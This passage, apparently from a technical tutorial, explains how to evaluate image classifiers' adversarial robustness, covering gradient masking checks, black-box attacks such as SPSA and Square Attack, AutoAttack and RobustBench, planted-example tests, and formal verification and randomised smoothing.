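A failed check is much stronger evidence about masking than a pass. Suppose, with made-up rates, that one defence in five masks its gradients, and that a reversed gap appears in 20% of evaluations of masked defences and 3% of evaluations of the others. A reversed gap then raises the probability of masking from 20% to about 63%, while a pass lowers it only to about 17%.

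A pass is somewhat stronger evidence if the check could easily have failed. An evaluator can make the comparison stricter by using the full budget for FGSM, running PGD with more than one loss until it levels off, and repeating both attacks at twice the budget. By Gomes's figures, repeating FGSM at twice the budget would have been enough to raise suspicion about both Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation.

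## Attacks that do not use the classifier's gradient

After a classifier passes the comparison, the evaluator should run attacks that could still succeed if its gradient were misleading. A sensible order is to repeat FGSM and PGD at larger budgets, try adversarial examples computed on a similar network, and then run AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack. If an attack within the original budget fools the classifier on an image where PGD failed, that image counts as an error, and the accuracy measured under PGD was too high. If none does, the classifier may be robust, or the attacks may have missed adversarial examples that exist.

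A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, so a black-box attack should not do better than a good white-box one. When it does, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples, because of either gradient masking or poor settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It also recommends checking that gradient-free and transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box attacks.

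### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack requires one prediction per image from the classifier and no access to its weights. The evaluator runs PGD on a substitute network, which must have usable gradients. Training the substitute on labels the classifier assigns, as Papernot and colleagues did, takes many more queries.

A transfer attack works only if the substitute and target networks make similar errors. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that more computation does not fix a poor match, because even a perfect adversarial example for the substitute may not fool the target. One model they tested lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

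If a defence adds a component to an existing network, an attacker can naturally use the network without that component as a substitute. One defence on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, takes an adversarially trained network and adds a layer defined by a differential equation. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when evaluators also used Auto-PGD examples computed on the original network.

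A failed transfer attack is much less informative, because a transfer attack with no effect can't outperform even a poor white-box attack. In *Fluently Lying* (2026), transferred examples had no effect on an object detector, while white-box attacks had a strong one. The paper counts this as evidence against obfuscated gradients, but leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

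### SPSA

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores. It can therefore work where backpropagation gives zero or a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues used it to lower the margin J(x), which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw n random patterns $v_i$, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
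2. Compute the margin at $x+\delta v_i$ and $x-\delta v_i$ for each pattern.
3. Estimate the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\delta v_i)-J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i .$$

4. Move the image against $\hat g$ and project it back into the box.

For small δ, the fraction is roughly $v_i\cdot g$, where g is the true gradient. For a single pattern v, entry j of the estimate is then

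$$v_j\sum_k v_k g_k = g_j+v_j\sum_{k\ne j}v_k g_k ,$$

because $v_j^2=1$. The second term averages to zero, so the estimate is correct on average, but it is very noisy. With n patterns, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about $\|g\|_2/\sqrt n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a typical gradient entry is only $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3072}$. With 256 patterns, the noise is about 3.5 times as large as a typical entry, and the estimate gets the sign of such an entry right only 61% of the time.

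Gomes used 256 samples and 15 steps, or 7,680 predictions per image at two per sample. When SPSA fails, the usual reason is too few samples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used 16 samples for most of its classifiers on 28-by-28 images, so the noise in the gradient estimate was about seven times the size of a typical entry. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one kind of kernel classifier, and the paper concludes that the others do not mask their gradients. But with so few samples, SPSA would probably have been weaker even if they did. The evidence that the remaining kind masks its gradients is better, because SPSA outperformed PGD there despite the noise.

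If the distance δ is very small, SPSA estimates the same gradient that PGD uses and can stop at the same small peaks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) warn in *Square Attack* that masking can affect finite-difference attacks for this reason. On the one-pixel curve B, SPSA with δ = 0.01 would turn back at the dip as PGD does, but SPSA with δ = 0.1 would continue past it.

SPSA can be effective with enough queries. Uesato and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to lower several defences' accuracy to near zero. PixelDefend's accuracy, for example, fell from 75% under the original type of evaluation to below 10%, with each pixel allowed to change by up to eight brightness levels.

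### Square Attack

Square Attack also needs the classifier's scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes random changes to the image and keeps the ones that lower the margin:

1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shift each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε.
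4. Keep the change if the margin falls, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the classifier errs or the queries run out.

With 10,000 queries, the attack halves the area of the squares eight times, so squares that start at 16 by 16 pixels on a 32-by-32 image would shrink to single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are especially sensitive to them.

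The attack keeps every pixel at the edge of the box, except those that would leave the valid range. This lets it jump over small peaks like the one on curve B. But on curve A it would miss the adversarial examples around 0.3, as FGSM does, while PGD would find them.

When Square Attack fails, it has usually run out of queries. After 5,000 queries, it had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network only to 53.1%, while AutoAttack as a whole lowered it to 44.0%. Square Attack also has nothing to guide its search if the scores it receives don't change, so the evaluator should give it raw scores instead of rounded probabilities.

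### Attacks that see only the label

Some attacks, called decision-based or hard-label attacks, need only the predicted label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original:

1. Search along the line between the wrong image and the original for a point at the decision boundary.
2. Add small random perturbations $u_i$ to that point. Record $\phi_i=+1$ if the classifier is wrong on the result and $\phi_i=-1$ if it is right.
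3. Average the products $\phi_i u_i$. The average points towards the misclassified side and approximates the gradient's direction at the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search back towards the original for a new boundary point.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 shortens the distance to the original. The attack succeeds if the final distance is within the budget. Because each query returns only a label, the attack usually takes thousands of queries per image, and it may stop at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest.

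Randomised classifiers are a particular problem for these attacks because the label near the boundary can change from one query to the next. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) reports that Boundary Attack, an earlier method of this kind, was ineffective against its randomised networks. This result is weak evidence of their robustness, and the paper includes it only as a sanity check.

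The label-only attack in *RayS* (2020) searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. It compares distances instead of losses, so a distorted loss doesn't affect it, and the paper proposes using it to detect "falsely robust" models. According to *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), RayS supports only ℓ∞ attacks that accept any wrong label. *RobustBench* (2020) found that RayS tends to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the defences' original evaluations. Label-only attacks are therefore more useful for exposing badly broken defences than for measuring how robust a sound defence is.

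### Interpreting black-box results

When a black-box attack does much better than a gradient attack, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack failed. *Keep It Real* reports that Hyperprior, one of the compression models it tests as defences, did well against attacks that used its own gradient, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks. Against another compression model, the attack using the true gradient was the strongest or close to it.

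The opposite result is much weaker evidence. SPSA did better than PGD on only three of the 25 networks Gomes tested, by 0.5 to 2 points. On two of these, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, its advantage was half a point, or one image in a sample of 200. Both attacks left these two networks with accuracies around 70%, while AutoAttack lowered them to 39%.

Gomes also tested a network whose developer trained it normally, except for clipping the gradients used to update the weights. These are its accuracies, in percent:

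| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.0 | 39.0 |
| SPSA | 41.0 | 29.0 |
| PGD | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | not tested |

PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, every attack gets stronger with a larger budget, and PGD with an unlimited budget reduces accuracy to 0%. By these checks, the network does not mask its gradient, yet it has no robustness at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The remaining sign of masking is the 42.5-point gap that made Gomes suspect it, but his undefended ResNet-18 has a gap of 43 points. An evaluator who used only SPSA would have measured 41% robust accuracy.

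### Random sampling and larger budgets

Athalye and colleagues suggest testing 100,000 or more random points in the box around an image on which the gradient attack failed. If blind sampling finds an error there, the gradient attack has missed something easy to find. But random points reach only large adversarial regions. Take a two-class linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size |w|. FGSM lowers its margin by 3,072ε|w|, while a uniformly random perturbation changes it with a standard deviation of

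$$\varepsilon|w|\sqrt{3072/3}=32\,\varepsilon|w| .$$

FGSM's change is 96 times this standard deviation, while the best of 100,000 random points typically reaches a little over four standard deviations. Sampling would therefore succeed only on images whose margin is less than about 5% of the largest margin FGSM can overcome, so Zhou and colleagues' failure to find errors with 100,000 random points is weak evidence for their defence.

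A larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under a good attack can't rise with the budget, and it should fall clearly when the budget doubles. If accuracy barely changes, as it did for Feature Scattering, the attack is probably failing at both budgets.

When the perturbation budget is large enough, the accuracy that the best possible attack would leave is known in advance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the classifier must always give the same label. With ten equally common classes, accuracy is then at most 10%. A budget of 1 lets the attacker substitute any image, including one the classifier labels differently, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. If accuracy under an attack is above these values, the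 attack is failing.

Passing this check is very weak evidence that an attack works well at smaller budgets. PGD with an unlimited budget reduced 24 of Gomes's 25 networks to zero accuracy, including five of the six he judged to be masking their gradients. An attack without a limit can usually find an error even when the gradient is poor.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines attacks that tend to fail in different ways, with fixed settings for every classifier. It runs them in sequence, each only on the images that have withstood the earlier ones:

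- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy:** 100 steps towards any wrong class.
- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR:** 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- **FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack:** a search for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes, treating the boundary as locally flat.
- **Square Attack:** one run of 5,000 queries.

The targeted version of DLR for a wrong class t is

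$$-\frac{s_y-s_t}{s_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(s_{(3)}+s_{(4)}\big)},$$

where s is a raw score and the subscripts in brackets give ranks from the highest score down. It needs at least four classes.

These accuracies, in percent, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* show why one attack isn't enough. Jacobian adversarial regularisation trains a network's derivatives with respect to its inputs. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in a layer, so the layer's output jumps when the set of winners changes.

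| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| PGD training, handwritten digits | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Jacobian adversarial regularisation | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
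| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Changing the loss and targeting each class accounted for most of the drop in accuracy on Adversarial Interpolation. FAB was ineffective against k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack was the strongest, but Square Attack performed badly against Jacobian adversarial regularisation. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. Across 49 networks, it was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

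AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, and so is the average, but robust accuracy is zero because every image has a known adversarial example. This is why the combined accuracy in the table is lower than any single attack's. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticised for averaging over attacks instead.

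In its first test, on those 49 networks from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, whose original evaluation had used 180 restarts of PGD, the two accuracies differed by 0.03 points. Several defences whose papers claimed record robustness were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training.

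AutoAttack has a separate version for classifiers that make random choices. It averages 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step, and its Square Attack keeps a change only if the change helps on average over 20 predictions. It leaves out FAB because FAB returns points so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the error. For each image, it uses the attack that does best on average over five runs, not the worst single outcome. This version lowered one classifier's accuracy from a reported 51.5% to 45.6%. Croce and colleagues caution that averaging gradients is often effective but may not be enough.

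### RobustBench and the position in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted networks with fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, instead of relying on their developers' results. To keep the standard attacks meaningful, Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. The leaderboard shows accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

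The k-winners-take-all network meets these rules, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks finished, which suggested that a longer search might find more adversarial examples. With 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which is 20 images in a test set of 10,000. An evaluator who sees this warning should run more restarts and look for an attack suited to the defence.

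Both tools remain standard in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack its standard tool. But development has slowed. AutoAttack's code last changed in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 listed 98 defences, none published after 2024. The highest accuracy against all known attacks was 73.71%, achieved by an adversarially trained network that also learned from 300 million synthetic images.

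Results labelled "AutoAttack" don't always come from the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raises its reported accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports a faster attack that lowered accuracy further than existing methods on nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations.

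The leaderboard gives some idea of how much AutoAttack misses. Adding another gradient attack with many targets lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points for 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary architectures, but the differences are larger for networks with unusual components. MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a network's internal values, had the leaderboard's highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered that to 73.10%, which is below the accuracy of the original network without MeanSparse. Evaluators should therefore treat a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack as provisional if it has an unusual component that no one has attacked directly.

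## Testing the attack and bounding robustness from below

An evaluator can test an attack by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For some classifiers, a verifier can prove that certain images have no adversarial examples, which gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, run the attack on classifiers whose true robust accuracy is zero by construction. They keep the whole network except its last layer, so the attack's gradient still passes through most of the original defence. For each test image, the usual settings are:

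1. Draw 999 random points from inside the box, keeping at least 5% of the budget away from its edge, and add the image itself.
2. Draw one corner of the box, where every pixel has moved by the full budget. This is the planted example.
3. Run all these points through the network and record the values that reach the last layer.
4. Train a new two-class last layer to separate the corner from the other points. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
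5. Shift the decision boundary until it lies 99.9% of the way from the closest inside point to the corner.
6. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the image.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and a score below 0.95 counts as a failure. Every image has an adversarial example on its planted classifier, so an evaluator can also run FGSM and PGD on that classifier and count the examples that both attacks miss, which can't be determined from the gap between them.

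A linear example shows how demanding these settings are. Suppose the recorded values are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the new layer weights each one by +1 or −1 to match the planted corner. The corner then scores 3,072ε above the original image, while the best of the 999 inside points scores about 100ε above it. The decision boundary lies only about 3ε below the corner's score. Each pixel value at the wrong edge of the box lowers the score by 2ε, so an attack fails if it makes more than one such mistake. FGSM succeeds in one step because the classifier is linear, but random search has practically no chance. PGD fails if its steps don't use the full budget. Ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, as in the flawed evaluation of combined networks, would end with a score about 99ε below the corner's.

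### Results on published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images to test the attacks originally used to evaluate 13 published defences, and 11 of the attacks failed the test. One of these was the attack on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken. The attack found only 4% of the planted examples, and its code let batch normalisation keep updating its statistics during the attack. Fixing this and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 raised the test score to 100%. The corrected attack also lowered the defence's robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

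Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must get past the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the new task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of a normal image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

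The more recent Ensemble Everything Everywhere defense combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* reports that the original evaluation passed the test on only 60% of images, failing to find planted examples on the other 40%. A stronger attack later confirmed that the published accuracy was far too high.

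### Passing the test with a flawed attack

Two of the 13 original evaluations passed despite being flawed. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the network had misclassified. The planted classifiers label every original image correctly, so the two labels are identical, which hides the mistake.

The other was the evaluation of Feature Scattering, whose accuracy is about 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Random search alone found over 75% of the planted examples, so the test was too easy. It was still too easy with 9,999 inside points instead of 999.

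An evaluator should therefore report random search's success rate next to the attack's score. This is especially important because Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack almost always succeeds. A high score is then little evidence of a strong attack unless random search does much worse.

Harder test settings can reveal differences between attacks that don't show up in easier settings. With the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, the model kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example lowered the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD, but FAB still found every example.

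An attack can pass even a demanding test and still fail on the real decision boundary. Suppose the last layer receives two values. One rises steadily as a pixel gets brighter, and the other produces the misleading slope of curve C. The original last layer uses only the misleading value, but the retrained layer can use the steady one to separate the planted example. PGD would then find every planted example, but it would miss every real one if it started from the original image.

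A failed test does not settle whether the defence is robust either. The attack missed known adversarial examples, but the original classifier may have none. An attack that fails the test may still break the defence, as happened with four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

### Indicators of attack failure

The planted test can show that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators that help find the cause, each paired with a fix. Most indicators need only quantities the attack already computes.

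| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA, or a loss on the raw scores |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned another point | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
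| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

To test for unstable predictions, the evaluator draws 100 points within a distance of 0.001 from the image and computes

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\,1\right),$$

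where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at each nearby point. The indicator triggers at 0.1. The average was 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1.00 for a defence that transforms images at random, but no more than about 0.03 for the other models.

The order of the checks saves computation. Pintor and colleagues first check ten images for missing gradients and unstable predictions, because either fault would make a full attack pointless. They then run the attack on all the images, look for silent successes, early stopping and transfer failures, and repeat the attack where necessary. If the attack still fails, they remove the perturbation limit on ten images.

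The table gives robust accuracies, in percent, from their repeated evaluations on 100 images each.

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack | Faults in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 9 | Noisy loss, early stopping, wrong point returned |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 0 | Noisy loss, early stopping, wrong point returned |
| JPEG compression with an altered output layer | 74 | 1 | Attack computed without the compression |
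| Detector based on changes in nearby predictions | 77 | 1 | Steps too small |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 3 | Steps too small, attack stuck in the rejection class |

The attacks on the last two defences used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so a small gradient produced a tiny step. Four of the researchers had helped develop deep neural rejection, and nobody had previously reported the fault in its evaluation. The indicators test how well the attack ran rather than how robust the classifier is, so none of them triggered for an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%.

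An attack can fail without triggering any of these checks. On curve C, the gradient exists, the loss changes smoothly near the image, and PGD converges and returns its best point. There is no substitute model, so only the unconstrained attack could reveal the failure, and its result depends on what lies outside the box.

False alarms are also possible. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size against six well-regarded defences, and it failed on at least two of the ten images for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable. For one defence, which kept 90% accuracy at 8/255, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, which is a good reason to doubt that evaluation. For the other five, failures far from the original image don't show how many adversarial examples the attack missed within 8/255. Gomes's unlimited PGD didn't fail this way on a network trained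 with extra unlabelled images, a method also among the six, so the attack's settings may explain some of the failures.

### Plotting a slice of the loss

A plot of the loss around an image can help an evaluator see what is stopping an attack. The evaluator picks two directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and computes

$$L(x+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2)$$

for a grid of values of α and β. One direction usually points towards an adversarial example, and the other is random and perpendicular to it. If no attack on the classifier has succeeded, a transfer attack may supply the adversarial direction. If every entry of both directions is +1 or −1, the allowed region is the diamond |α| + |β| ≤ ε. A grid of 41 by 41 points needs 1,681 predictions for one image.

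Plots are most useful for comparing versions of the same defence. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the evaluators found a surface full of spikes. Holding the random choices fixed made it much smoother, though a large dip remained. Averaging over the random choices gave a more stable overall shape with small spikes, which suggested that EOT would help. But the plots didn't show that the rule for combining the layers' predictions also caused masking. The evaluators discovered this by attacking a version without the rule.

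A smooth loss surface is not evidence of robustness. In Pintor and colleagues' paper on the Slope measure, even an undefended network has a smooth surface, though with many peaks and dips. The surface's shape also depends on the choice of loss function. For a network trained with defensive distillation, the surface looks like a step function with cross-entropy but is smooth when the loss uses the raw scores, although the network's predictions are the same.

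The biggest limitation is that a plot covers very little of the box. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has $2^{3072}$ corners, and a slice along two sign patterns passes through only four. A spiky slice is a good reason to distrust a gradient attack, but a smooth one doesn't rule out adversarial examples in other directions or around other images.

### Proving that an image has no adversarial example

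A verifier tries to prove that the true class has the highest score everywhere in the box. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which it succeeds, so

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Many networks use ReLU units, which return their input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a made-up network with two such units and one pixel, whose change δ lies between −1 and 1. Its margin, the true class's lead, is

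$$m=1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta).$$

The lowest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. A verifier that bounds each unit separately can't prove this. Each unit can reach 1, but not at the same δ as the other. The separate bounds allow both units to be 1 at once, so they only give m ≥ −0.5.

Bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each unit between straight lines. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

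$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines are (1 + δ)/2 and (1 − δ)/2. They add up to 1 for every δ, so m ≥ 0.5 and the proof succeeds. In a deep network, the α-CROWN method carries such lines back from the scores to the pixels and adjusts each α to raise the bound. The adjustment uses gradients, but every allowed α gives a valid bound. A poor search can only loosen the bound, so gradient masking can't inflate certified accuracy.

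If the bound is still too low, branch and bound picks a unit and treats z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. With enough time this settles every image, but k uncertain units can produce up to $2^k$ cases. Another exact method, mixed-integer linear programming, represents each uncertain unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1.

### The interval between proof and attack

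A stronger attack can narrow the interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack by lowering the upper end. Lee and Chandrakasan compared mixed-integer bounds with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained to be provably robust at 8/255. The verifier certified 22.40% of the images, and PGD left 23.49% accuracy. Repairing PGD's gradients lowered this to 22.86%, so PGD's weakness accounted for more than half of the original interval. For one handwritten-digit classifier, the exact robust accuracy was 52.40%, but the repaired attack left 54.09%, so it missed adversarial examples on about 1.7% of the images.

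A better verifier can narrow the interval from below. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, 2026) studied an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 32/255 on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The network's accuracy under PGD was 63.5%. α-CROWN certified 0.5%, and adding branch and bound raised this to 12.5%. Their own method certified 49%, at an average of 49 seconds per image. The network was the same throughout, so a wide interval doesn't show that a classifier is weak or that its gradients are masked.

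### What verifiers can certify in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six convolutional networks trained to make certification easier. The verifier was the competition winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The right-hand column gives the possible range of true robust accuracy, and the upper end counts every undecided image as robust. All figures are percentages.

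| Data and budget | Network | No attack | Certified | Undecided | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 | 66.0–72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 | 60.3–74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 | 35.5–36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 | 34.6–35.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 | 27.8–30.2 |
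| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 28.4–32.4 |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so the wide one may be more robust. The verifier would need more than seven days for the standard network's 658 undecided images alone if it handled them one at a time. At 8/255, the ranges are narrow, but the networks misclassify over 40% of unchanged images.

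In the competition, the best tool settled 80% of 200 selected problems on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, within 100 seconds each. On a TinyImageNet network with 3.6 million parameters, the best result was 89%. These rates don't apply to whole test sets, because the benchmark's developers removed the images that were easiest to certify.

The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The best tool solved all 18 problems selected for it, but some of those problems allowed a change to only one pixel. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. A larger perturbation budget leaves more units uncertain, and each uncertain unit makes the bound looser or adds cases to check.

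Verifiers can also make mistakes, and the competition tests for these mistakes by planting adversarial examples that PGD has difficulty finding. On these 60 problems, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave eight incorrect or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations. A proof may therefore not hold for the network as it actually runs when an image is extremely close to the decision boundary.

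### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation and p > ½ the probability that the network labels a noisy copy correctly. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

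can then change the majority label, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula comes from the case of a two-class linear classifier. If the image is a distance d from the decision boundary, noise leaves it on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). For a given p, a straight boundary is the worst case, so any other classifier with the same p is also safe within that distance.

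The evaluator has to estimate p by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly. The evaluator can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a safe distance of 0.62. If an attack first succeeds at a distance of 1.5, the evaluator still doesn't know whether a perturbation between these two lengths could succeed. Even if the network labeled 100,000 copies correctly, the safe distance would rise only to 0.95.

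For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean distance of 0.62 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.8/255, because changing all 3,072 inputs by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√3072. Smoothing works with networks of any size, but using 1,000 noisy copies requires 1,000 predictions per image. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so it provides no lower bound on the robustness of the original network without noise.

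## Attacks designed for one particular classifier

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks compute gradients through the whole network, including any part that makes those gradients useless. The fourth, Square Attack, has a limited number of queries. A classifier that hinders all four will score well whether or not it is robust. An adaptive attack can avoid this problem because its designer knows how the defence works and can bypass the part that hinders the standard attacks.

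In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed adaptive attacks for 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. They estimate that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of the 13 had therefore already faced some kind of adaptive attack, but their developers often reused one that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The new attacks used known techniques, such as BPDA, EOT and changing the loss function, and were simpler than those in the original papers.

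One of the 13 defences trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels. Comparing FGSM with PGD would not have revealed the problem with its published evaluation, because PGD beat FGSM, as it should. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because an iterated attack from the original image tended to beat PGD from a random start. Both attacks took ten steps of ε/10, too few to converge reliably. Such a short run may also explain the difference between them, since after a random start it often falls short of the full budget, as in Mustafa and colleagues' evaluation.

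### Finding the part that blocks the gradient

Building an adaptive attack usually takes five steps:

1. Read the defence's code and list everything it does to an image before it returns a label.
2. Remove or replace the parts that could block the gradient.
3. Choose a loss that measures how close the attack is to success.
4. Run an iterated attack on the simplified classifier.
5. Classify the resulting images with the original defence, and count only the errors it makes.

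The last step lets the evaluator change almost anything in the second. A bad simplification makes the attack weaker, but it can't produce a false success.

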